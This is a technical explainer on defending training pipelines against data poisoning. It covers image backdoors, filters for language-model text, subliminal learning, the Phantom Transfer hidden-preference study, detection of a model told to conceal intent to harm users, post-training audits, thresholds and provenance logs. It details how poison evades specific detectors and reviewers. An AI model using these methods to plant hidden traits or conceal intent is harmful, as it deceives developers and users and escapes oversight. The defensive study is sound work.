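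This is an argument from examples, not a formal proof of impossibility, and it doesn't mean that detectors are useless. It means that each one depends on an assumption about the attack or the clean data, and fails when that assumption is false:

- Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples have different activations. An attacker can design poison for which they don't.
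- Some detectors assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. A hat fits neither description.
- Others assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can help.
- Methods that split the data among many voting models assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Many useful features are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when the training data contains k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

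s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor has to be strong in this sense, because the trigger has no effect without poisoned examples and works reliably with them. A natural feature that was even stronger would make a better backdoor than the attacker's.

To estimate feature strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack they tested. They then removed the 10% of examples most closely linked to strong features and trained again. The table shows accuracy on photos with the trigger in three of their eight tests. Low accuracy means the backdoor still works.

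| Defence | 1.5% poison, wrong labels | 5% poison, correct labels | 10% poison, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 20% | 51% | 57% |
| SPECTRE | 20% | 51% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 31% | 86% | 72% |
| Assuming poison doesn't help accuracy | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| Assuming the trigger is the strongest feature | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests and reduced accuracy on ordinary photos by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. SPECTRE did very well in its own researchers' tests but barely helped in the three shown here.

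The new method also has problems. In one test with 5% poison, the strength estimates failed at first because the backdoor was already so well established that more poisoned examples didn't strengthen it. The researchers found the cause by looking at the poisoned examples, and then trained on smaller subsets. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned couldn't diagnose the failure this way. Clean data also has a strongest feature, so a method that always removes 10% will discard good examples when there is no attack. And few developers can train 100,000 models to check one dataset, even if the models are small.

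### Limiting each example's influence

A developer who can't identify the poison can try to reduce its effect. In principle, a small amount of poison should do little harm if the developer chooses the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the best model for the clean data makes m mistakes on it, and an attacker adds p poisoned examples. That model makes at most m + p mistakes on the combined data, so the chosen model also makes at most m + p mistakes there, and therefore at most m + p on the clean data. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data would then add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate on the clean training data. On Enron, however, the attacks added 21 points to the error rate on the test data.

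The difference arises largely because software minimises a loss that has no upper limit, so one badly fitted example can count as much as many ordinary mistakes. Software uses such a loss because minimising the number of mistakes is too hard to compute for large problems. Koh and colleagues suggest trying losses with an upper limit, but warn that these make training harder and may let an attacker steer it towards a poor solution.

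Stronger regularisation, which reduces the effect of any single example, generally made the damage worse in the Enron tests when the defender used the centre-distance detector. A heavily regularised model can't fit both the clean emails and the poison, so it fits the clean emails less well.

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much each training example can influence a model. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor F. For k examples, the factor is at most Fᵏ. With F = 1.01, a harmful outcome that had a 1% chance without poison has at most a 12% chance with 250 poisoned examples. But F = 1.01 is extremely strict. With F = 2.7, ten poisoned examples allow a factor of about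 20,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient during training and adds random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from clean data. Geiping and colleagues tried a version of this on CIFAR-10. Getting their attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by more than 20 percentage points. They limited the combined gradient of each small group of examples instead of each example's own, so their test is better evidence of how the noise affects accuracy than of how full differential privacy would perform. They also found that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the poison to account for it.

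Other training methods, such as Yang and colleagues' EPIC, drop the examples that seem to cause the harm. EPIC's task is easiest when a developer trains a network from scratch, because few of the poisoned photos are then effective. When a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% of the poisoned photos are effective, so EPIC has many more to find.

### Defences tested against informed attackers

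*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a pattern in this research: once a defence treats some property as a sign of poison, a more advanced attacker can suppress that property and keep the harmful effect. A convincing evaluation therefore needs adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Some recent papers include them, with mixed results.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the predictions of a suspect network with those of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. The paper tests this defense against two adaptive attacks with 5% of the training data poisoned. In one, the attacker varied how much of the trigger each image contained and how visible it was. Many poisoned images escaped detection, but most of these had only a weak trigger, and the filter caught most of the images with a strong one.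 The defense uses CLIP as its trusted reference, but CLIP was itself trained on pictures and captions collected from the web, the kind of data that Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a better result for a method that works during training. Networks tend to learn backdoors faster than ordinary features, so the method adds a side branch to absorb whatever the network learns first. In one adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker designed triggers that the network would learn more slowly. The defence still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.99% to zero, and it raised accuracy on ordinary photos from 88.2% to 94.5%.

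In both papers, the people who built the defence also designed the attacks on it, and they may not have found the best ones. A stronger attack can do much more damage. In Koh and colleagues' study, the loss detector limited one of the older attacks to a 10% error rate on Enron, but an improved version designed to get past this detector reached 24%.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, recommends combining anomaly detection with robust training methods and filters that account for how trustworthy each source is. The attacker then has to satisfy several conditions at once, which can greatly reduce the damage on some data. In Koh and colleagues' tests on handwritten 1s and 7s, 1% poison raised the error rate from 0.7% to 4% when the attacker could ignore the slab detector, but barely raised it when the poison had to satisfy both the slab and centre-distance limits. On Enron,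 the slab detector reduced the damage by only a few percentage points.

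## Screening text for language models

Web text has no labels and few fixed fields, so developers of language models screen it with different tools. Most of these were built to remove junk such as spam and broken pages, and they detect poisoned text only if it resembles junk. Developers can run the tools that need little compute on a whole crawl and use the more compute-intensive ones only on smaller datasets.

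The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, for a model of 13 billion parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while processing the text without training takes about two. Screening the whole dataset with a model of the same size would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for training. Using a network with 100 million parameters instead would add about 0.3%.

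### Removing duplicates

The simplest filter hashes every document and keeps one copy for each hash. It misses a news story that two sites print under different headlines, because any difference changes the hash. To find near-duplicates, the software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If each version of the story has 100 distinct runs and they share 90, J is 90/110, or about 0.82.

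Comparing every pair is impractical, since 200 million documents form 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A method called MinHash reduces the number of comparisons. It hashes all the runs in a document and keeps only the smallest value, which is the same for two documents with probability J. It does this with 100 different hash functions, arranges the results in 20 groups of five, and compares two documents only if all five values match in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is more than 99.9% for the two news stories and about 5% for documents with J = 0.3. MinHash needs no language model and runs on ordinary processors.

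Near-duplicate removal also discards good text that follows a template, such as weather reports that differ only in the numbers, or short program files that begin with the same licence. In a language with little text online, encyclopedia articles written from templates may make up much of the available text. Near-duplicate removal reduces 250 copies of a poisoned page to one, but it does not remove 250 poisoned pages that are each worded differently.

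### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a score of how surprising a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a document has 1,000 such tokens, and an attacker inserts a trigger of three tokens, each with a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises only to 20.7, because it is averaged over all 1,003 tokens. But if half of the document consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the perplexity is about 1,000. Documents that train a model to write gibberish, like the 250 in the earlier experiment, have to contain gibberish, so a perplexity filter would probably catch them.

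Many developers screen text with a model that only counts short word sequences, which runs fast on ordinary processors. Scoring 260 billion tokens with a 100-million-parameter network would take one graphics processor running at 100 trillion operations a second about six days.

The score depends on the scoring model's training data. A model trained on standard English assigns low probability to Scots, Jamaican Patois, poetry and program code, even when they are well written. A developer can use a separate model for each language, but the rarest languages may not have enough text to train one.

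### Word frequencies

Comparing word counts with those in trusted data, as described earlier, can find a rare trigger that perplexity averages away. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, a study of poisoned fine-tuning data that first appeared in February and has since been revised, use this ratio:

ratio(w) = f_new(w) / (f_ref(w) + 1/N)

Here f is a word's share of all the words in a dataset, and 1/N, a small number based on the size of the reference dataset, prevents division by zero. Suppose both datasets contain a million words and N is a million. A string that appears 250 times in the new data and never in the reference has a ratio of 250, while "the" has a ratio of about 1. The filter removes every sample that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers used a third, harmless dataset and allowed the filter to flag at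 most 5% of its samples.

Counting words takes one pass through the data and very little computation, but the filter tends to flag harmless code. It splits text at spaces, so it treats fragments of code as "words" that never appear in prose. Among other samples, the researchers' filter removed a short sorting function, a database query, the skeleton of a web page and a harmless paragraph about Mark Twain. Dialect spellings or words from a rare language would cause the same problem if the reference data lacked them.

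### Quality classifiers

A developer can also train a classifier to distinguish text worth keeping, such as encyclopedia articles and books, from random web pages. The classifier scores each new page from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles the good examples, and the developer drops the pages with low scores. Simple versions add up a weight for each word and can process a whole crawl on ordinary processors. In a version that needs more computation, a large language model rates about a hundred thousand pages, and the developer trains a small network to predict those ratings and uses it to rate the rest.

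The classifier learns the style of its good examples as well as their quality. It may give a low score to a forum post with sound advice on repairing a tractor because of the post's slang and spelling, or to fluent text in a dialect that isn't used in encyclopedias. An attacker can exploit this by writing poison in the style of an encyclopedia. Unless the developer included poison among the bad examples, the classifier hasn't been trained to reject it.

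### Review by another language model

A large language model can assess a sample's meaning, which none of the cheaper filters do. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini first to list suspicious themes from up to 1,000 samples, and then to flag each sample in the dataset that matched a theme.

Reviewing every example with a language model is practical for the 52,000 short exchanges in the fine-tuning data, but much less so for a web crawl, where even a reviewer a tenth the size of the trained model would add about 3% to the compute needed for training. The reviewer also wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, compared with 3.6% for the word-frequency filter. At 7.8%, it would discard 20 billion of 260 billion tokens. A reviewer looking for harmful themes may remove histories of persecution or medical advice about poisons, and it will be less reliable in languages that were rare in its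 own training data.

### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to summarise a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Once every document has an embedding, the developer can apply the anomaly scores described for images and emails. Embedding the documents takes about as much computation as measuring their perplexity with a network of the same size. Storing 768 numbers for each of 200 million documents takes about 600 gigabytes.

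A thousand pages in Faroese among millions in English would probably have embeddings far from the rest, and so would the only good article on an obscure disease. Fitting the detector separately for each language helps with the Faroese pages but not with the article. Many embedding models also process only the first few hundred tokens of a document, so a trigger further down doesn't affect the embedding.

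### Tests on known attacks

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters worked on attacks other researchers had published. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter caught. In all but the first test, the developer had been told about the attack.

| Poisoned data | Word frequencies | Language model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Samples containing an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
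| Answers that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Innocent-looking answers that encode other information (two versions) | Not tested | 100% |

In the trigger test, the word-frequency filter raised no false alarms. The reviewer flagged 6% of the samples without the trigger, but these were objectionable for other reasons. For the encoded answers, the researchers gave the code to a stronger reviewer, GPT-5, which removed all 1,035 encoded samples in each version and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

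These results justify running such filters, but each attack left something to find, either a strange word or a meaning that a well-informed reader could recognise.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, researchers reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model that has been told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student may then answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

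One proposed explanation uses steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model towards some behaviour when added to its activations. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a similar way, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers also learns the shift.

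The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one test, the student model's answers named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Earlier experiments had also found little or no transfer between unrelated models.

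### A hidden preference that passed the filters

*Phantom Transfer* makes that conclusion harder to defend. It describes ordinary-looking fine-tuning data that carried a hidden preference for Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom without naming the subject. The samples were short answers to everyday requests, such as converting 15 °C to Fahrenheit or putting a sentence into the passive. The preference transferred even when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it came from different companies.

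The researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Over 32 training runs with four models, an average of 51% of the answers named the hidden subject, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

The researchers then tried the filters on data generated by Google's Gemma 3. They gave some filters help that no real developer would have, such as a clean version of the same dataset for comparison or a full description of the attack and its subject. They also had another model paraphrase every answer. In the table, the middle column shows the range across the four subjects, and the last column shows the average of 16 training runs.

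| Defence | Poisoned samples removed | Answers naming the subject after training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of samples at random | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary data | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Reviewer looking for suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Reviewer told exactly how the attack worked | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
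| Paraphrasing every answer | None | 36% |

The word-frequency filters flagged poisoned samples about as often as clean ones, so they were not detecting the poison. The small differences in the last column don't mean much either. Removing samples at random appeared to make the result five points worse than the 51% average for the same data without any defence. Only paraphrasing had a clearly larger effect, and it still left the preference far above its level after clean training.

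The informed reviewer found a few traces. From the British dataset, it removed a list of things people forget to buy for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrasing model replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags." But most of the samples contained no such wording, and the preference persisted without it.

The reviewer scored low partly because the researchers had already used the same model to discard samples in which it detected any favour towards the subject, leaving little for it to find. A different reviewer might catch more. But an attacker can test poisoned samples against a popular reviewer before releasing them, so the test isn't unfair.

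It is unclear how the preference passes from teacher to student. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn in their initial training to associate the same subtle patterns of wording and framing with a country or a person. Steering vectors don't seem to explain the transfer fully. When the researchers steered a teacher towards a subject and left its open praise in the data, students usually picked up less of the preference than from the filtered answers.

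### Retests of the outlier detectors

The researchers also tried activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest, as well as a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the hidden subject after training on the samples that each method left:

| Hidden subject | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
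|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

None of the four outlier detectors stopped the attack, but this was a harder test than they were designed for. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a network trained on the suspect data, and here they were given embeddings from a general-purpose model that was not trained on it. They also look for a minority that differs from the rest, and in these datasets every sample was poisoned. The results show that a developer can't rely on these methods with off-the-shelf embeddings, but they are weaker evidence of how the methods would perform on a mixed dataset with a network trained on it.

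The classifier had a great advantage because it was trained on 12,000 samples of each type of poison. Even so, it was right only 40% of the time when labelling samples as clean or as favouring one of the four subjects, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and stopped only that attack. It removed all but 4,266 samples of the British data, yet the model trained on them still named the UK in 36% of its answers.

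### How far the result reaches

Every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, which is plausible if a developer buys or downloads a complete fine-tuning set from one supplier, but not for a web crawl. The effect also depended on the share of samples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, unlike the backdoors that needed about 250 documents regardless of dataset size. Limiting how much data each source may supply should therefore help here, though it hardly helps against those backdoors. Mixing in clean data should also help, if the developer has enough trusted data.

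All the answers were short because the data was meant to teach models to be concise. Longer answers might reveal more to a reviewer or carry a stronger preference, but the study doesn't show which. The researchers couldn't see anything wrong with the samples, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would. They usually trained only one model for each combination of subject, model and defence, so the averages are more reliable than the individual figures.

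A preference for a country may also be easier to plant than a dangerous skill. The researchers tested one other type of target, a model's claims about itself. After training on poisoned data, the model claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after training on clean data.

### Looking at many samples together

Draganov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that harmless variations in a model's answers can carry information that no check can detect by examining one sample at a time. If each sample contains only a trace of the signal, a check that combines many samples has a better chance of detecting it.

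Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, measured the difference. The method uses a base model, which has had only its initial training and not the later training that makes it an assistant. The base model computes how probable each text xᵢ would be if it came from an assistant with trait A or trait B, and the developer adds up the differences:

score = Σ [ln P(xᵢ | A) − ln P(xᵢ | B)]

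A single number list gave little indication of whether an owl-loving or a train-loving model had written it. The score ranked an owl-lover's list above a train-lover's 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 30 lists from each model, this rose to 96%. A gain of this size is expected statistically, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Language models asked directly which assistant had written the lists reached 61% and 68%.

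The gap was wider for a more worrying trait. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now, and removed answers that gave this away. With 30 answers, the base model's score distinguished this model from an ordinary one 94% of the time, while the language models used as reviewers did no better than chance. However, the method needs a list of suspected traits to compare, and the experiments used only models with about 7 billion parameters.

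A developer usually doesn't know what to suspect. Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily help: Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared a teacher model's activations and gradients on subliminal and ordinary data, and found nothing relevant when the trait came from an instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, had more success by searching for the instruction that best explains a dataset. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

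1. It replaces the model's system prompt with adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. It asks the model to put those numbers into words.
3. It builds up the description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, using only lists of numbers. Seven other methods of searching for an instruction never did. SALVE also worked on datasets that failed to change the student, so it can reveal a hidden trait before any student has learned it. It could also describe flattery or ill will hidden in a selection of 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, even with a model unrelated to the one that selected the pairs.

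SALVE is the most promising of these checks for use at ingestion, because it does not need a list of suspected effects or a full training run. But its main experiments did not include *Phantom Transfer* data, and all the datasets were built to have a hidden effect. A single description may capture only the strongest influence in a dataset, and the model sometimes invents details. For example, one recovered description of a flattering assistant included unrelated remarks about carbohydrates.

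### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues advise developers to add audits after training and to combine them with records of where the data came from and checks on whole datasets. They recommend examining the model's internals as well as its answers to questions.

Their own audits had mixed results. They asked the models trained to favour Reagan simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was and where their loyalty lay, and GPT-5 checked the answers for anything odd. It flagged every evaluation of these models, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. It seldom identified the problem, and for two of the four models it never mentioned Reagan. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a third judges the conversation, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

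A backdoor made the audits less reliable. The researchers poisoned half of the data in one version, where the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. Direct questions raised an alarm in 80% of evaluations for one model but in no more than 20% for the other three, compared with 10% for the clean model.

An ordinary ability test might have revealed more. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 29% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on poisoned answers written by Gemma 3, compared with 56% after training on clean answers from the same source. The gap was smaller with answers written by GPT-4.1: 61% for poisoned and 70% for clean. A developer wouldn't have the clean version, but could compare the score with those from similar fine-tuning runs. A low score would be a reason to investigate, though poor data could also cause it.

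In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the hidden trait in the changes that training makes to a model's parameters. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The task-specific changes differ between datasets, but the teacher's trait should push the parameters the same way every time. They therefore look for a direction in which the average change is large compared with its variation. Strengthening the change in that direction made models bring up the hidden trait in answers to unrelated questions, and removing it suppressed the trait with almost no loss of ability.

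The tests covered only preferences for animals, and the method needs several varied datasets from the same source. It also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to strengthen the change and read the model's answers to find out whether there is a trait and what it is.

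## Setting thresholds and acting on an alarm

A developer who uses several of these checks has to combine them into one procedure for deciding whether to accept, reject, or quarantine a batch. Quarantining a batch means keeping it where no training job can read it until somebody has investigated.

### A working order

1. Verify the signature on the manifest, then the hash of each file. If the signature is invalid, reject the batch and contact the publisher by another route. If a hash doesn't match, download the file again, and reject it if the second copy fails too.
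2. Parse the files, which means turning their bytes into records. Reject files that the software can't read.
3. Apply the schema rules, and quarantine the batch if too many records break them.
4. Compare the batch's distributions with the reference data, and quarantine the batch if they have changed too much.
5. Score the individual examples, and remove or quarantine those above the threshold.
6. Accept and sign what remains.

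The developer checks the manifest's signature before the file hashes, because matching hashes from a forged manifest don't show that the files are authentic. Both checks come before parsing, because some formats can contain code that runs when a program loads them, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Crawled web pages usually have no publisher's signature, so the developer can only hash them on arrival and parse them on a machine with no access to the training store.

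The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. An average price is unreliable if half of the prices are missing. If every distance in a batch has changed from miles to kilometres, an outlier detector may flag thousands of records, whereas a distribution comparison raises one alarm that points to the cause. This order also saves computation, since hashing reads each byte only once, while scoring may require a neural network.

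The checks continue after ingestion. The NSA tells developers to verify the training database's certificate whenever a training run accesses the database. If this check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

The agencies' advice on quarantine has changed. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners wrote that suspicious data "should not be stored". Read literally, this would leave an engineer nothing to investigate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarizes changes to other joint guidance that the NSA also signed, including new advice on quarantining and testing data before internal use.

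### Choosing a threshold

For any check that produces a score, the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a batch with a given score is bad, B the cost of training on a bad batch, and H the cost of holding back a good one. Holding the batch is cheaper on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (B + H)

Suppose using a bad batch costs the online shop 19,000 euros in poor predictions and repairs, and holding back a good one costs 1,000 euros. The shop should then hold back any batch with more than a 5% chance of being bad, even though most of its alarms may be false.

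Few developers know p, but they can estimate it from past batches if they know which ones were bad. At Meta, Shankar and colleagues compared methods at the threshold that caught 90% of the bad days, because engineers considered a tool useless if it missed most failures. A developer who doesn't know which past batches were bad can raise an alarm whenever a score is higher than 95% of past scores. This threshold adapts to the data, but with a daily check it produces about 18 alarms a year even if every batch is good.

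Past batches are less useful for setting thresholds against poison than against bugs. Most developers have seen many bugs but no confirmed attack, so they can't measure how often a threshold would catch one. They can add harmless test examples to a copy of the data and count how many the check flags, but the result applies only to poison that resembles the test examples.

### 250 poisoned documents among 100 million

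The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a crawl contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person about nine years, and a reader who has just approved 4,000 harmless ones may well approve a poisoned one too.

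The developer can instead discard everything the filter flags. This removes 1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so two or three would probably do nothing. A developer with plenty of text may readily accept this loss, although it can be disproportionately large for dialects, program code and rare languages.

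Discarding flagged documents works only while the true positive rate stays high. The false positive rate is 1% in every row of the table, so the developer always loses a million clean documents. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant for 250 to get through.

| True positive rate | Poisoned documents removed | Poisoned documents left | Needed for 250 to get through |
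|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 248 | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 225 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| 1% | 2 or 3 | 247 or 248 | 253 |

In the last row, the true positive rate has fallen to the false positive rate, and the filter is no better than deleting 1% of the documents at random. The general rule is

odds of poison after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

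Before filtering, the odds that a document is poisoned are about 1 to 400,000. If a filter flags 99% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones, a flag multiplies those odds by 99. If the two rates are equal, a flag leaves the odds unchanged and gives no information. The rates were nearly equal for the word-frequency filters in the previous section on the *Phantom Transfer* data.

A second filter could make human review possible. If it also caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, the documents flagged by both would include about 245 poisoned ones and 10,000 clean ones. One person could read those in about a month. But real filters often make related mistakes. A word counter and a perplexity filter may both flag a page of program code, for example, so many more than 10,000 clean documents would probably remain.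 Human review also helps only if a person can see the poison.

### Too many alarms, or too few updates

People stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false, which is known as alert fatigue. If a team looks after 40 pipelines, and a daily check on each raises a false alarm on 5% of good days, the team will get about two false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, its alarm will be mixed in with about 60 false ones. Testing many fields separately produces even more false alarms.

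Shankar and colleagues found that engineers, when asked what they needed, stated a minimum recall but not a minimum precision, although they would ignore the alerts if precision fell too low. The engineers also wanted each alert to identify the broken field or group of fields. Because of staff turnover, many were responsible for fields that somebody else had created, and they couldn't be expected to know which values were normal.

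Comparing a suspicious day with earlier unusual days can speed up the investigation. If its statistics resemble those of last Thanksgiving or Christmas, the cause may be a holiday. A team can also rank its alarms by urgency, so that someone is called at night for an invalid signature but not for a modest shift in customers' ages, which can be checked in the morning.

Blocking too much data is also harmful, because the old model stays in service. A spam filter that gets no new data for a week doesn't learn from that week's spam. An attacker could exploit a strict gate by sending obvious junk, which would keep every batch in quarantine and the model out of date.

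The developer can reduce this loss by quarantining only the affected source or field and training on the rest. The developer can also let training go ahead but keep the new model out of service until the data passes, as in the design by Shankar and colleagues. The company then loses little time to a false alarm and one training run to a real one, and the previous model is still running. Engineers should also keep several earlier models in case they discover a fault only after release and have to revert.

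A team also needs a rule for alarms that nobody answers. If the alarm suggests a bug in a minor field, the software might drop that field after a few hours and continue. It should never accept a batch with an invalid signature just because time has run out.

### Tracing a later discovery

Some bad data will pass every check, and the developer may learn about it months later. The developer then needs to find out which models trained on it, and can do so only if it recorded each model's training data at the time.

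| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Source, time, manifest, signer, and the hash of each file and document |
| Checks | Version of each check, its threshold, a hash of the reference data, and all scores |
| Decision | Accepted, quarantined or rejected, by whom and why |
| Training | Batches used, code and settings, starting model, and a hash of the finished model |

The log should also include the scores of accepted examples. If researchers later report a new kind of poison, the developer can look for past examples that scored just below the threshold. Storing a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte score for each of 100 million documents takes only 3.6 gigabytes.

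Suppose the developer learns in March that a website served poisoned pages from June to August. The log shows which batches contained those pages, and the training records show that model A used them. The developer trained model B only on clean data but started from model A, so model B may have inherited the backdoor. A search of model B's own data would miss this, which is why the table includes the starting model. The NSA likewise asks developers to track the data used to train each model's predecessors.

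An investigation can also begin with a model that misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes "poison forensics", a technique that traces an attack seen in a released model back to the training examples responsible. This requires the examples themselves, not just their hashes. If privacy rules or storage costs force the developer to delete old data, keeping the hash and source at least allows a later lookup.

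An intruder who can edit the log can hide where the poisoned data came from. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

### Who may change the thresholds

An insider who can change a threshold could raise it for an hour, let one batch through and lower it again. Every hash would still match, because the insider wouldn't have tampered with the data. Replacing the reference data has the same effect, because the new content then counts as normal.

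The NSA guidance's advice on signing revisions to data also works well for thresholds, although the guidance has no rule about who may change them. A developer can keep thresholds and reference data under version control, require a signature on each change, and have a second person approve it. The approver should not be someone waiting for the blocked batch, since an engineer with a late release has a reason to loosen the check.

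Before approving a change, the second person can run the new threshold on past batches and see which decisions would change. If a higher limit would have removed 30 false alarms but also let through last year's worst fault, both people should know that before they agree. Temporary exceptions need an end date, because otherwise they tend to become permanent.

### What the NSA and NIST ask for

The NSA guidance of May 2025 covers most of the procedure above. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends that developers run anomaly detection before training to remove suspicious examples. It also recommends cleaning the data regularly, especially before every training or fine-tuning run. The guidance suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though such a certificate doesn't cover poison that nobody has found.

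The agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious material out of web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations without the resources to examine crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

For backdoors, later results from Souly and colleagues contradict the agencies' advice to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Extra clean data may still help against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data.

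In NIST's taxonomy, which is also voluntary, Vassilev and colleagues recommend verifying downloads with hashes and filtering the data, but warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Data sanitization works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. They cite a proof that defence is impossible in general against certain attacks on a subgroup of the data, such as all records of one type of customer.

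Vassilev and colleagues also question the evidence for many defences. Researchers test defences under different assumptions, so the results are often not comparable. Defences that appear strong often soon fail against new attacks, and many have only experimental support and no mathematical guarantee. They therefore advise treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, and designing that system to limit the harm if an attacker controls the model's output. For example, a bank could let a model recommend a payment but not make one.

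They deliberately don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The NSA guidance doesn't give numerical thresholds for anomaly detection either, so each developer has to weigh the tradeoffs.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires protection against data poisoning only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures for these systems must suit the circumstances and risks, and must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The article does not mention hashes, signatures or anomaly detection, and it sets no error rates.

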